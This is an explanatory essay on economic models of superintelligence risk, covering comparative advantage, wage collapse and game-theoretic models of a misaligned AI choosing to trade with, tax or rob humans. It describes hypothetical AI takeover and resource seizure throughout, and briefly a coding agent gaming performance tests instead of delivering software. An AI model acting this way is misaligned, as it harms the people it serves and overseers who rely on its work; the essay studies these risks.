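# Economic arguments about the risk from artificial superintelligence

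## Superintelligence risk as an economic question

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. For more than two decades, some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that such a system could kill or permanently disempower everyone if it were misaligned, meaning that its goals gave little or no weight to what humans want. Economists came to the subject late and disagree about it. Some hold that even a misaligned ASI would respond to incentives, so its power and bad goals alone do not determine the outcome. Others study the incentives of developers (the companies and state projects that build frontier AI) and conclude that competition pushes them to take more risk than is good for everyone else. Both groups start from the same account of why an ASI would be dangerous.

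### The case for catastrophe in four steps

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, divides the usual case for existential risk from AI into three parts and then lists its gaps. Her second part contains two separate claims, and separating them gives four steps.

The first is that people will build capable systems that pursue goals. They have a commercial motive to do so, because an AI that finds its own means to an end saves its owner the work of specifying them. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), by the economist Henry Thompson, compares this to a driver who asks a mechanic to fix an odd noise but doesn't write out the procedure, because working out the procedure is most of the job. Grace doubts that buyers will want AI to have much of this freedom. Employers often prefer someone who predictably follows the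 rules to someone who advances the company's success in unforeseen ways, and buyers may want the same from machines.

Second, the system's goals will be wrong. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent system need not have good goals. A designer may state the wrong goal, or state the right one but end up with a system that has some other goal that happened to score well during training. Grace replies that learning from examples may work better than this suggests. Image generators almost never leave the nose off a face, and a system that learned human values that well could be close enough, though nobody knows how close it would need to be.

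The third step is the claim that resources help with almost any goal. A robot that has to clean a factory does better with more supplies. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Their goals are compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but they conflict once both projects run short of energy. An AI that seeks resources because they help with its goals is called acquisitive. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the idea on agents whose desires are picked at random. He found some biases, including towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. These are tendencies across many possible agents, which is a weaker result than a prediction about any particular one. The step also applies only to agents that look far ahead. As Grace points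 out, a player who cares only about the current timed chess game has no reason to accumulate wealth in order to play better chess.

Last, humans hold resources that the ASI could use (land, energy, metals, the atoms in their bodies) and cannot stop a stronger agent from taking them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Thompson quotes, Bostrom called existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of building such a machine. Grace objects that modern people are powerful because they inherit the work of millions of others. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, and the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. This is a good reason to doubt that one system slightly cleverer than a person could overpower everybody. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that a system as capable as the definition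 of ASI requires, or very many copies of a lesser one, could do so.

An AI system might become more capable by improving itself. Bostrom's book describes a series of such improvements that takes a system from modest abilities to radical superintelligence in a short time. AI developers already delegate some of their programming to AI. As Thompson notes, OpenAI reported in 2025 that its employees used its coding agent Codex for routine jobs, such as renaming code and writing tests.

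The four steps are unproven but worth taking seriously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, which goes back to Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Someone gives a superintelligence the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclips and facilities for making them. It bears people no malice, but no number of paperclips is ever enough, and people own materials it can use. Thompson's version reduces these materials to a single input, zinc, which is needed to make paperclips and is owned by humans.

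### Why economists think they have something to add

Price theory studies how agents with limited means choose among ways of reaching their ends, and how prices and penalties shift that choice. It takes the ends as given, however strange, so it can be applied to a paperclip maximiser that needs zinc. The maximiser can buy zinc, steal it or mine it elsewhere, and it will pick whichever option leaves it the most resources for making paperclips. Thompson suggests adding "economizing" to the list of habits, such as self-preservation, that almost any goal would encourage. If he is right, anything that makes trading more or less advantageous relative to taking will change what the ASI does, even if nobody repairs its goals.

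The two fields also share a basic picture of an agent, which *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2022) traces to expected utility theory. For each action, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the action with the highest total. Naudé quotes a description of AI researchers as trying to build a "synthetic *homo economicus*", the perfectly rational agent of the textbooks. He concluded from this that systems built on these lines stay confined to narrow problems and so pose little threat. He was writing in November 2022, and such systems have not stayed confined since. Firms now give computing capacity to AI agents that decide for themselves how to use it, a situation that Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements models in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026).

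The economist's reassurance and the safety researcher's alarm both rest partly on the assumption that an AI will maximise utility, like the agent in economics textbooks. Grace notes that no physical system can do this exactly, because the computation is intractable, and that useful AI systems may fall well short of it. They might behave like someone trying to make a supermarket chain profitable, with no consistent plan to reshape the universe to that end. Such a system is less likely to seize everything it can, but also less likely to respond to penalties as price theory predicts. Evidence that AI systems don't pursue goals consistently would therefore weaken both the alarm and the reassurance.

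Economic work on ASI risk addresses two questions: how an ASI would treat humans, given its incentives, and why humans would build a dangerous one, given theirs. An ASI's treatment of humans depends on what it gains from people alive and working compared with what it gains from their resources alone. Developers, investors and governments decide whether to build it, and they do so before any ASI exists. Optimism about one question does not justify optimism about the other. Thompson, who is fairly optimistic about how an ASI would treat humans, assumes that people will probably build one. Grace doubts that there is market demand for extreme goal-seeking, but still expects the market to supply more of it than is good for society, because some of the harm will fall on third parties.

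### Six concepts, with an example of each

An *incentive* is anything that makes an action more or less worthwhile than it would otherwise be. Suppose a paperclip maker can buy a tonne of zinc for $100 or steal it at a cost of $20, so it steals. If theft also carries a $200 fine that it expects to pay half the time, the expected cost of stealing rises to $120. It now buys the zinc, although it cares about paperclips exactly as much as before. Human societies depend a good deal on incentives, since most ill-disposed people behave tolerably because they would not gain by behaving worse. Grace suspects that incentives can hold in check a narrower range of bad goals in more capable creatures. One reason is that a thief clever enough never to get caught would not have to pay the fine.

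*Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative that one gives up. Pinter's recurring example is a coding agent that can spend computing capacity on the software its owner wants or on passing performance tests without delivering the software. If an hour of working on the software earns the firm $50, ten hours of gaming the tests cost it $500, even though it has already paid for the machines. This cost restrains the agent only if the agent cares about the firm's income, as Pinter assumes it does.

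*Discounting* is the practice of counting later payoffs for less than present ones. The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff one period later is worth today. With δ = 0.9, $100 next year is worth $90 now, and $100 the year after is worth $81. A payment of *x* every year for ever, starting today, is worth

*x* + δ*x* + δ²*x* + … = *x* / (1 − δ).

Suppose an orchard yields $100 of fruit a year, or $500 of timber if the owner fells it at once. An owner with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 values the fruit at $1,000 and keeps the trees. If δ is 0.5, the fruit is worth only $200 to the owner, who fells the trees. The owner is indifferent at δ = 0.8. An agent with a discount factor near 1 is called patient, and much of the argument about ASI depends on whether an ASI would be patient.

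A *property right* in law is a claim that a court will enforce. For example, the holder of the deed to a zinc mine can have trespassers removed. An armed gang that controls the mine gate has no deed, but it has a *de facto* property right if it decides who digs, keeps the proceeds and expects to be there next year. The expectation matters because a gang that expects to lose the mine soon will strip it instead of keeping the shafts in repair. No court could enforce a claim against an ASI stronger than every government, so in that world all rights, including the ASI's, would be de facto.

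An *external cost* is harm from an activity that falls on people who did not agree to it and that the actor does not pay for. If a factory saves $10 by dumping waste into a river and the farmers downstream lose $30, the factory gains from dumping even though the parties together are $20 worse off. Thompson observes that an ASI could harm people this way by polluting as it worked, even if it wanted nothing they owned. The concept applies equally to developers, because a company that releases a risky system collects the revenue while the risk is spread over everybody.

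*Reasoning backwards*, or backward induction, is the standard way to solve a game in which players take turns. One works out what the last player would do, then what the previous player would do knowing this. Suppose a landlord is deciding whether to keep a tenant's $1,000 deposit, and the tenant threatens to sue. If suing costs the tenant $3,000, the tenant will not sue, and the landlord, knowing this, keeps the money. If a small-claims court cuts the cost to $100, the tenant gains $900 by suing. The threat is now credible, so a landlord who would rather not lose in court returns the deposit. Thompson uses the same method to work out when a misaligned ASI would trade with humans and when it would rob them.

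### A thin literature

Economists "have written little about existential risk from AI", Thompson notes, and most of that work weighs faster growth against a chance of extinction. It assumes that a misaligned ASI does harm, and so leaves out the incentives the ASI would face. Naudé's 2022 survey found much the same gap. He cited earlier complaints from Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, from William Nordhaus and from Joshua Gans that economists had studied jobs but hardly looked at runaway growth, catastrophe or the problem of giving AI the right values. Naudé called existential risk from AI "still science fiction", but he wanted economists to work on it anyway.

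The gap has narrowed a little. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) classifies scenarios ranging from human extinction to general abundance; its title uses the field's slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Pinter cites two further theories of misalignment, by Ely and Szentes (2025) and by Chassang (2026), in which natural selection acts on AI systems' preferences. The wider profession has focused on other concerns. In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in a public statement calling for urgent preparation for AI's economic effects, announced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Large-scale job displacement is the only risk named in the text that Axios printed in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

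One of its signatories, Tyler Cowen of George Mason University, had been asking for something more specific since 2023. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had argued that natural selection would probably favour AIs over humans, and he put the chance of doom above 80 per cent. Cowen replied on his blog, in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), that such a strong claim deserved a formal model. He said the model should include the fact that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, so selection favours pleasing AIs, at least for a while. It should also include people's ability to offer AIs contracts that reward good work, as they do with employees. A month later he complained on the podcast *EconTalk* that after some twenty years of serious discussion there was not "a single model done". When he shared Thompson's paper in *Some Economics of Artificial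 Super Intelligence*, he said that the people predicting doom were still "dropping the ball".

Some people thought Tyler Cowen's request for a mathematical model of AI risk was misconceived. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an actual mathematical model* asked what model, tested against what data, could have shown ten million years ago that the descendants of chimpanzees would threaten the descendants of ground sloths, which lived on a different continent. That is a fair point about forecasting from data, but Cowen also asked for something easier, a statement of assumptions clear enough that others can change one and see what follows.

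*A basic economics style model of AI existential risk*, a LessWrong post, starts from the textbook model of an exchange economy, in which people have fixed stocks of goods and trade them at market prices. It then gives an AI the option to kill everyone else and take their goods before trading begins. Suppose the AI and two humans each hold 10 units of zinc and 10 of wheat. The AI can get more zinc by trading away wheat, but if it kills both humans, it has 30 units of each. Any agent that always prefers more to less will kill, whatever its tastes. The post acknowledges that adding this option feels "almost like cheating" and offers the result as a baseline. The result depends on the assumptions that the AI loses nothing in the act of killing and that nobody in the model produces anything, so killing people forfeits no future output. A reader's comment on the post proposed dropping the second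 assumption, since people who can make things at a lower opportunity cost than the AI may be worth more to it alive.

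## Comparative advantage: would a superintelligence gain from trading with humans?

The hope that humans would be worth more to an ASI alive than dead rests on comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a good if they can make it at a lower opportunity cost than someone else, even if they are worse at making everything. The English economist David Ricardo published the classic example in 1817, and his reasoning holds however large the gap in ability is. Critics of the hope accept this reasoning but doubt that it applies to an ASI that could take what humans have.

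### Ricardo's result

Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, imagined that England needs 100 men for a year to make some cloth and 120 to make some wine. Portugal needs 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine, so it is better at both. If each country makes both, they use 390 man-years in total. If England makes all the cloth and Portugal all the wine, they produce the same goods with 360. When they swap one lot of cloth for one lot of wine, England saves 20 man-years and Portugal saves 10.

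The same logic applies when the productivity gap is much wider. Suppose that in an hour an ASI can make 1,000 widgets or 100 units of food, and a human can make one of either. To make a unit of food, the ASI gives up 10 widgets, while the human gives up only one. The human therefore has the comparative advantage in food, despite being a hundred times slower at producing it. At a price of 5 widgets per unit of food, the human gets 5 widgets for an hour's work instead of one, and the ASI gives up 5 widgets for a unit of food instead of 10. Any price between 1 and 10 widgets leaves both of them better off. This would still be true if the ASI were a million times faster at both jobs, because it would still give up 10 widgets to make a unit of food.

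The ASI's gain is small, though. At best, it pays just over one widget for an hour of human work and saves almost 9, which it could have made in about 32 seconds. If it needs longer than that to explain the job, collect the food and check the quality, the work is not worth buying at any price the human would accept.

### Trade compared with displacement

Ricardo's theorem compares trade with self-sufficiency. Each party can refuse a deal and live on what it produces alone, so neither accepts terms that leave it worse off than that. The theorem does not guarantee the human a wage above that level. If a person working alone cannot produce enough to survive, a trade that gives them 10% more may still leave them with too little.

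The theorem also leaves out what the ASI could do with the human's resources. Suppose the land and energy that keep the human alive would let the ASI make another 20 widgets an hour. Trade would gain it at most 9 widgets an hour, and forcing the human to hand over the food for nothing would gain it only 10. Displacement, which means removing humans and using their land, energy and materials for the ASI's own production, would gain it 20, more than any possible trade. This hourly comparison ignores what the ASI would lose in a fight and how a patient ASI would weigh the future, both of which Thompson's model includes.

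*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, an older blog post, makes the same point in units of energy. A human needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the human swaps a video for two hamburgers, the AI gets the video for 10 joules instead of 20. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the human used to make one. The post assumes that the human makes 100 videos a day and that the world lasts one day, and concludes that the AI would try to seize the energy even if its chance of success were one in 50,000. That figure is too low because it ignores the trade the AI would give up. The day's trade saves the AI 1,000 joules and the human's energy comes to a million, so the AI would need a chance of about one in 1,000, which is still too low a threshold for most humans to want to rely on.

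Ricardo saw that his result depended on resources staying where they were. He wrote that English capitalists and consumers in both countries would be better off if Portugal made both the wine and the cloth, with English capital and labour moving there to make the cloth. He thought they stayed at home because owners worry about capital they cannot watch over and people dislike leaving their own country. Nobody can turn human labour into ASI labour, but land and electricity can pass from human use to an ASI's use, and the attachment to home that Ricardo described would not prevent this.

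Who owns the land also matters. A person with secure title could rent the land to the ASI for, say, 15 widgets an hour, stop working and buy more food than the land had ever produced for them. A tenant whose work is worth at most 10 widgets an hour could not outbid the ASI and would lose the land. Without secure titles, the ASI would not have to pay anyone.

### Sunlight for Earth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that ASI would kill everyone, has applied this objection to sunlight, in reply to people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else in it. An ASI that wanted as much energy as possible would surround the Sun with collectors. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so the ASI would lose that fraction of the energy if it left a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. The same fraction of $170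 billion, Yudkowsky's figure for Bernard Arnault's fortune, is about $77. Arnault wouldn't notice losing $77, but a stranger still has no reason to expect him to give it to them.

Humans are unlikely to be able to trade for sunlight, because they would have to turn their share of it into more of what the ASI values than the ASI could produce with the same light. Yudkowsky compares this to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him a single biscuit. Even if Arnault were willing to pay that much for a biscuit, he would buy a cheaper one elsewhere.

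The argument requires an ASI that always wants more energy and cares nothing for humans. Yudkowsky defends the first premise by arguing that a company whose AI was content with one solar panel in the woods would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. The argument depends on the second premise more than the comparison with Arnault suggests. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone alive, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An ASI that cared about people even slightly could spare that much. Yudkowsky would agree, since his point is that the size of the solar system would not lead an ASI to leave people enough energy if it didn't care about them.

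He also remarked that Ricardo's law never guaranteed that horses would escape the glue factory once cars arrived, or that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land. This is true, but neither case is a counterexample to the law. As a reply on LessWrong pointed out, the law assumes parties who own themselves and can walk away, and horses never traded with their owners. If a dictator of England had conquered Portugal, he would still have done best to put the Portuguese to work on wine. But comparative advantage doesn't determine who keeps the proceeds, so they would have received only what he chose to give them.

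### Are humans like horses?

The number of horses and mules in the United States rose to about 26.5 million in 1915 and fell to 3.1 million by 1960 (Kilby, 2007, *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*). Tractors caused much of the decline. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) cites a 1943 study in which Southern farmers cut their operating costs per acre by up to half on some jobs by replacing mules with tractors. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* (The Geography of Transport Systems), observes that there was always a wage at which all these horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

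People disagree about how grim this story is. Talk of glue factories is partly figurative. Csorba's figures show that only 6 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940 were slaughtered for animal food in federally inspected plants. By 1956 the share was about 49 per cent, and most of the meat went to dogs and cats. The number of horses has since recovered. An industry survey found 9.2 million in 2003, though Kilby warns that other counts from about that time were far lower because they left out many owners. EquiManagement's *Horse Industry Statistics Veterinarians Should Know* gives 6.7 million from a 2023 survey. The recovery came from people who keep horses for pleasure, so humans in the same position would need an ASI that enjoyed having them around.

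Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three reasons why humans would fare better than horses did. Engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses because they were better by roughly the same factor at everything a horse did. AI's advantage over humans varies by task, since it may do the work of a thousand programmers but only two economists. Humans, unlike horses, can also use new technology such as tractors. Finally, humans will own the AIs and will spend part of the proceeds on things other humans make.

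The first reason is weaker than it looks. Different ratios across tasks create gains from trade, but they don't prevent displacement in the widget example, where the ASI is 1,000 times better at widgets and 100 times better at food. Tabarrok concedes that wages can fall even while human output rises, because AI may make the things humans produce so plentiful that their price collapses. The second reason is better, but it requires jobs in which a human with a machine does more than the machine alone. The third assumes that humans remain in charge, so it has little bearing on a misaligned ASI.

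### Wages below subsistence

The worry about wages does not require anyone to steal anything. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical ones. This is a lower bar than ASI. Epoch AI starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

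*Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ, where *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

Here *Y* is output, *A* the level of technology, *L* labour, *K* capital such as machines and buildings, and *W* land. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is

*a* *A* *L*ᵃ⁻¹ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ.

Since *a* is less than 1, this falls as the number of workers rises. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and the other two exponents are 0.2 each. If AGI multiplies the workforce by 32 and nothing else changes, the wage drops to a quarter of what it was. If capital also grows 32-fold, the wage still drops to half, because all those workers and machines share the same land. Technology would have to double the output from any given inputs to restore the original wage.

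Technology might keep wages up for some time. Wages have risen since the Industrial Revolution because innovation outran population growth, and AGI could speed innovation up. Epoch AI expects this to end because physics limits how productive anything can become. Growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, fixed resources such as land and energy push wages down, as they did in farming societies. In those societies, wages could not stay below what a worker needed to live, because workers starved and the resulting shortage of labour raised wages again. With AGI, the floor would instead be the cost of running the AGI, which could be well below the price of a human's food.

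Epoch AI guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. It thinks comparative advantage would not prevent this, because a person can have the lowest opportunity cost in some job and still earn too little from it to eat. It is still fairly optimistic about human welfare, because people might live on investments, state benefits or charity, though it adds that they could lose these too, through expropriation or violent revolution.

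The forecast depends on AGI being interchangeable with human labour, on some essential resource being fixed, and on innovation slowing down. Models that vary these assumptions give different results. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages rise as automation spreads and then fall. They stay high while labour is scarcer than capital, and drop steeply once machines can replace workers at the margin. In the economist Pascual Restrepo's 2025 model, as summarised in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), total wages end up no lower than before AGI, although labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero. Output in his model grows in proportion to computing power, so a fixed stock of land doesn't limit it as it does in Epoch AI's model. Which of these two models is right about wages therefore depends a good deal on whether land and energy become scarce before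 innovation runs out.

### Why human work might keep its price

The most influential reply is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024). Smith accepts that AI may become better than humans at everything, but points out that it needs computing power, which is limited at any given time and which humans do not need. Suppose one gigaflop of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour of medicine or $2,000 in an hour of electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200 an hour. Using the AI as a doctor produces $1,000 less than using it as an engineer, so the human gets the medical job despite producing a fifth as much.

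The human's pay then depends on the price of computing power. To match the human doctor, the AI would need a fifth of a gigaflop, which is worth $400 in engineering, so it would lose money by taking over the doctor's $200 of work. But if people build so many chips that a gigaflop costs only $100, a fifth of one costs $20, and the doctor can charge no more than $20. In Restrepo's more general model, wages likewise settle at the value of the computing power that would replace the worker.

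Smith replies that the argument holds under any amount of abundance, because a richer society finds more uses for AI, which raises AI's opportunity cost. He is right that computing power will always cost something, but the amount needed to replace one person may not always cost more than feeding that person. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a rebuttal, objects that comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in settings far from the one economists developed it for.

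Smith acknowledges that his argument depends most on AI being limited by chips, rather than by energy, which humans also need. If more energy is all it takes to make more computing power, the owners of AI could outbid people for fuel and even food. He doubts that this will happen soon because chip factories are hard to build and their cost has doubled about every four years. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he described it as a case for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

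A second reply is that people want some services only from other people. They may prefer a human therapist or a handmade table, however good the alternative, and may like having things that are hard to get. Smith imagines a society with an income of $10 million per person, where people readily pay $300 for a haircut.

Economists also cite the Baumol effect. When some industries become much more productive, their products get cheaper, and spending shifts towards industries that have improved more slowly. As Tabarrok notes, Google made research far easier, but people spend little of the resulting gains on Google itself and a good deal on restaurants and healthcare. If AI makes most things nearly free, a large share of income could go to whatever still needs a human. He admits that the argument would fail if people came to spend their money on something that only AIs could make, such as status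 goods in a virtual world.

### When the AI is the buyer

These last two replies depend on human customers. They could support wages in a world where people own the AIs and collect the profits, which Smith says he is assuming. A misaligned ASI that owned most things would not need haircuts or want a human therapist. The Baumol effect would not help much either, because it relies on buyers who want a variety of things. People soon have enough search results and spend their money on restaurants instead, but a paperclip maximiser would always want more paperclips and would buy whatever inputs produced them most cheaply. It would pay for human work only if that work was a bottleneck in production that it could not yet automate.

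Humans might have work of this kind for a while. Many tasks that are easy for people, such as moving about and handling objects, are hard for computers, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this observation to Restrepo's model and finds that essential physical jobs can stay with humans for a long time if automating them takes enough computing power, and forever if computing power has an upper limit. An ASI with few robots could therefore need humans for physical work, though it would also have a strong reason to build more robots.

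Smith's argument about scarce computing power also applies when the buyer is an ASI. An ASI short of chips would gain by hiring people for work they could do, because it would have better uses for the chips. That gain lasts only while chips are the constraint. When energy or land becomes the constraint instead, humans are using up what the ASI is short of, and the calculation with 20 widgets applies.

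In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) argues that even very weak creatures have something to sell. She is answering the common claim that an ASI would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants. She points out that ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes or chasing other insects off crops. A million of them eat about $3 of sugar a day, and she estimates that for $5 they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria. Humans don't hire them because nobody can explain the job to an ant, but an AI could explain a job to people. Grace grants that ants can do things humans can't, whereas AI will probably do everything better than humans at some point, so the market for human skills may not last.

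In her other example, the ants need no skill. If they understood an offer of honey in the garden in return for leaving the house, both sides would gain, because the householder would save the trouble of killing them. Humans could similarly offer to move out of an ASI's way without a fight. In return, the ASI would give them at most as much as it would lose by fighting.

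## Trade, tax or steal: Thompson's model of a stronger AI

An ASI that could seize what humans own would pay for it only if seizing it were worse for the ASI. Thompson looks for things that could make seizure the worse option. His ASI wants zinc for paperclips and gives human welfare no weight. He sets up four games between the ASI and humanity, each harder for humans than the one before, and works out what both sides would do. He gives the payoffs as letters and only ranks them, so the numbers below are invented to fit his rankings.

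### Humans who can punish theft

In the first game, the ASI either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, humans can ignore the theft or pay to recover the zinc and punish the ASI. They might fine it, cap its electricity or computing power, cut off its internet access or keep a bond it posted for good behaviour.

Suppose the ASI gains 5 by trading and 100 by stealing unpunished, but loses 50 if humans punish it. After a theft, humans lose 40 if they do nothing and 25 if they respond. Reasoning backwards, the ASI expects humans to respond, so it trades to gain 5 rather than lose 50. If humans would lose 60 by responding, they would do nothing, and the ASI would steal.

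Thompson infers that humans might sensibly tolerate some theft by an ASI, as societies tolerate some crime because perfect policing would cost too much. But an ASI that knew this could keep each theft just small enough that punishing it wouldn't be worthwhile. Humans who expected many thefts might then punish the first one at a loss to deter the rest. The game can't show this because it includes only one theft. It also assumes that humans notice every theft and know who committed it.

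He thinks the same reasoning holds if the ASI wants chips, political power or human labour, and if it uses fraud or blackmail instead of force. But he claims this only for a moderately powerful ASI. A much stronger one could evade or undo any punishment, and he assumes that it can in his other three games.

### Humans who can leave

In the second game, humans live in the territory of one ASI, and other ASIs of equal strength control the territories nearby. The game repeats for ever. Each year the local ASI can trade, steal everything or "skim", which means taking little enough that humans still want to stay. Humans see what it does and can then move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory. Their fixed rule is to leave for good if the ASI ever steals everything.

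Suppose the local ASI gets 100 in the year it steals everything and 10 a year afterwards from the production that remains. Skimming brings in 40 a year. Trading brings in only 5 a year because the ASI has to pay the market price, so it is never the best choice. The ASI skims if it is patient enough to give up the larger first-year gain from stealing for a higher income in later years.

Thompson calls this a "market for theft" and compares it to the economist Charles Tiebout's 1956 theory that people choose among towns by moving, so towns compete for residents through their taxes and services. Here the ASIs compete by stealing less. The threat to leave is credible as long as the rival would take less than the local ASI does when it steals everything, for example because the rival needs less zinc or is somewhat kinder.

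Humans leave only after the ASI has robbed them, so the option to leave does not stop an impatient ASI from robbing them once. The option also protects workers and machinery, which can cross a border, but not farmland or zinc deposits. Humans may also have nowhere to go if the ASIs collude or one of them becomes much stronger than the rest.

### One ASI that rules alone

The third game removes the exit option. Thompson borrows its logic from the economist Mancur Olson, whose *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) distinguished roving bandits, who rob a place and move on, from a stationary bandit, who controls a territory and robs the same people every year. Roving bandits leave their victims with little reason to produce anything worth stealing. The stationary bandit does better by taking a fixed share and letting people keep the rest, because they then keep working and saving.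 He also has a reason to stop anyone else from robbing or killing them. Olson called this stake in the subjects' future output an encompassing interest.

An ASI with no serious rival would be in the stationary bandit's position, provided that human output was worth something to it. Thompson uses comparative advantage to argue that it would be, since the ASI may have better uses for its computing power than making zinc. Only the ASI makes choices in this model. Each year it trades with humans, taxes them or steals everything, and again trading is never its best choice.

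Let *S* be what the ASI gets from stealing everything once, *T* the yearly tax and *s* what it can still take each year from people it has ruined. By the formula for a payment that recurs for ever, taxing is worth

*T* / (1 − δ),

where δ is the ASI's discount factor. Stealing is worth *S* now and *s* in every later year, which comes to

*S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ).

The ASI taxes if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) turns this into *T* ≥ *S* − δ*S* + δ*s*, and rearranging gives

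δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right-hand side is the extra amount the ASI gets this year by stealing instead of taxing. The left-hand side is how much its takings fall the following year, discounted by one year. With *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 10, the condition is 90δ ≥ 60, so the ASI taxes if δ is at least 0.67. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and stealing 190. At δ = 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and stealing 110. The same formula applies to the choice between skimming and stealing in the second game, because Thompson gives its payoffs the same structure.

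The tax would be heavy. According to Olson, a self-interested autocrat raises taxes until a further increase would shrink the economy enough to reduce his revenue. Suppose humans would make 160 tonnes of zinc a year untaxed, and that their output falls in proportion to the tax rate, reaching zero at 100 per cent. The ASI then collects most at a rate of 50 per cent. Humans make 80 tonnes, the ASI takes 40, and people keep a quarter of what they would have had without it. They would get something in return, because any project that raises output by more than twice its cost benefits a ruler who takes half of that output. The ASI might therefore pay for roads, vaccines or protection from other AIs.

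Thompson expects an ASI to be patient enough to tax because it has no natural lifespan and can back itself up. But a ruler who may lose his territory next year has little reason to preserve it, however long he expects to live. Olson thought that an autocrat with no reason to care about the future behaves like a roving bandit. If an ASI has a discount factor of 0.95 but expects a 30 per cent chance each year of losing control to a rival or a successor, next year's zinc is worth only 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 of this year's, which is just low enough for it to steal.

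Opportunities to invest can also make an ASI favour stealing. Suppose it cares about the distant future as much as about today, but can use zinc to build factories that build more factories, doubling its stock every year. A tonne this year is then worth two tonnes next year, so the ASI acts as if δ were 0.5. With these payoffs, stealing is the better choice at any growth rate above 50 per cent a year, however long the ASI expects to live.

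A patient ASI might limit its own power. Thompson notes that rulers have sometimes done this to encourage investment, and suggests that an ASI could adopt a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share. People would make more zinc if they believed the ASI would keep to the limit. They might not believe it because, as Olson argues, no judge can overrule an absolute ruler, so nobody can hold him to a promise. Even an ASI that meant to keep its word would therefore have trouble getting people to make more zinc.

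### Humans who keep nothing worth stealing

In the last game, the ASI has only one chance to take from humans. Thompson suggests this could happen if many powerful AIs had shaky claims to the same zinc. An ASI that expects no future income from humans would seem certain to take everything.

His solution comes from the economist Peter Leeson, whose *Trading with Bandits* (2007) modelled villages in nineteenth-century west central Africa that dealt with better-armed trading caravans. The villagers kept few goods in stock, and the caravans traded with them on credit, paying first and receiving the goods later. A caravan could not steal ivory or rubber that nobody had gathered yet, but it could pay someone to gather it.

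In Thompson's version, humans move first. If they produce a large surplus, the ASI can get 100 by stealing it, and does so. If they produce only enough for themselves, theft would get it just 10. It would do better to ignore them and use its time elsewhere, which we can suppose is worth 40. Its other choice is to pay humans now for zinc that they will make later. Call the value of this trade to the ASI *E* and the value of ignoring humans *I*. Since the zinc arrives later, the trade is worth only β*E* today, where β is the discount factor over the wait. The ASI pays in advance if β*E* ≥ *I*, which is the same as

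β ≥ *I* / *E*.

If *E* is 50 and *I* is 40, β must be at least 0.8. Humans can work this out beforehand, so they produce only for themselves. A patient ASI then pays them to make more, and an impatient one leaves them alone.

Trade has to be worth much more to the ASI here than in the earlier games. When the ASI could tax, Thompson ranked trading below robbing people who were already ruined (5 against 10 in the example). Here he ranks trading above ignoring humans, and ignoring humans above robbing people who have little. Those rankings may be right for different situations, but if trade were still worth only 5, the ASI would not pay, however patient it was.

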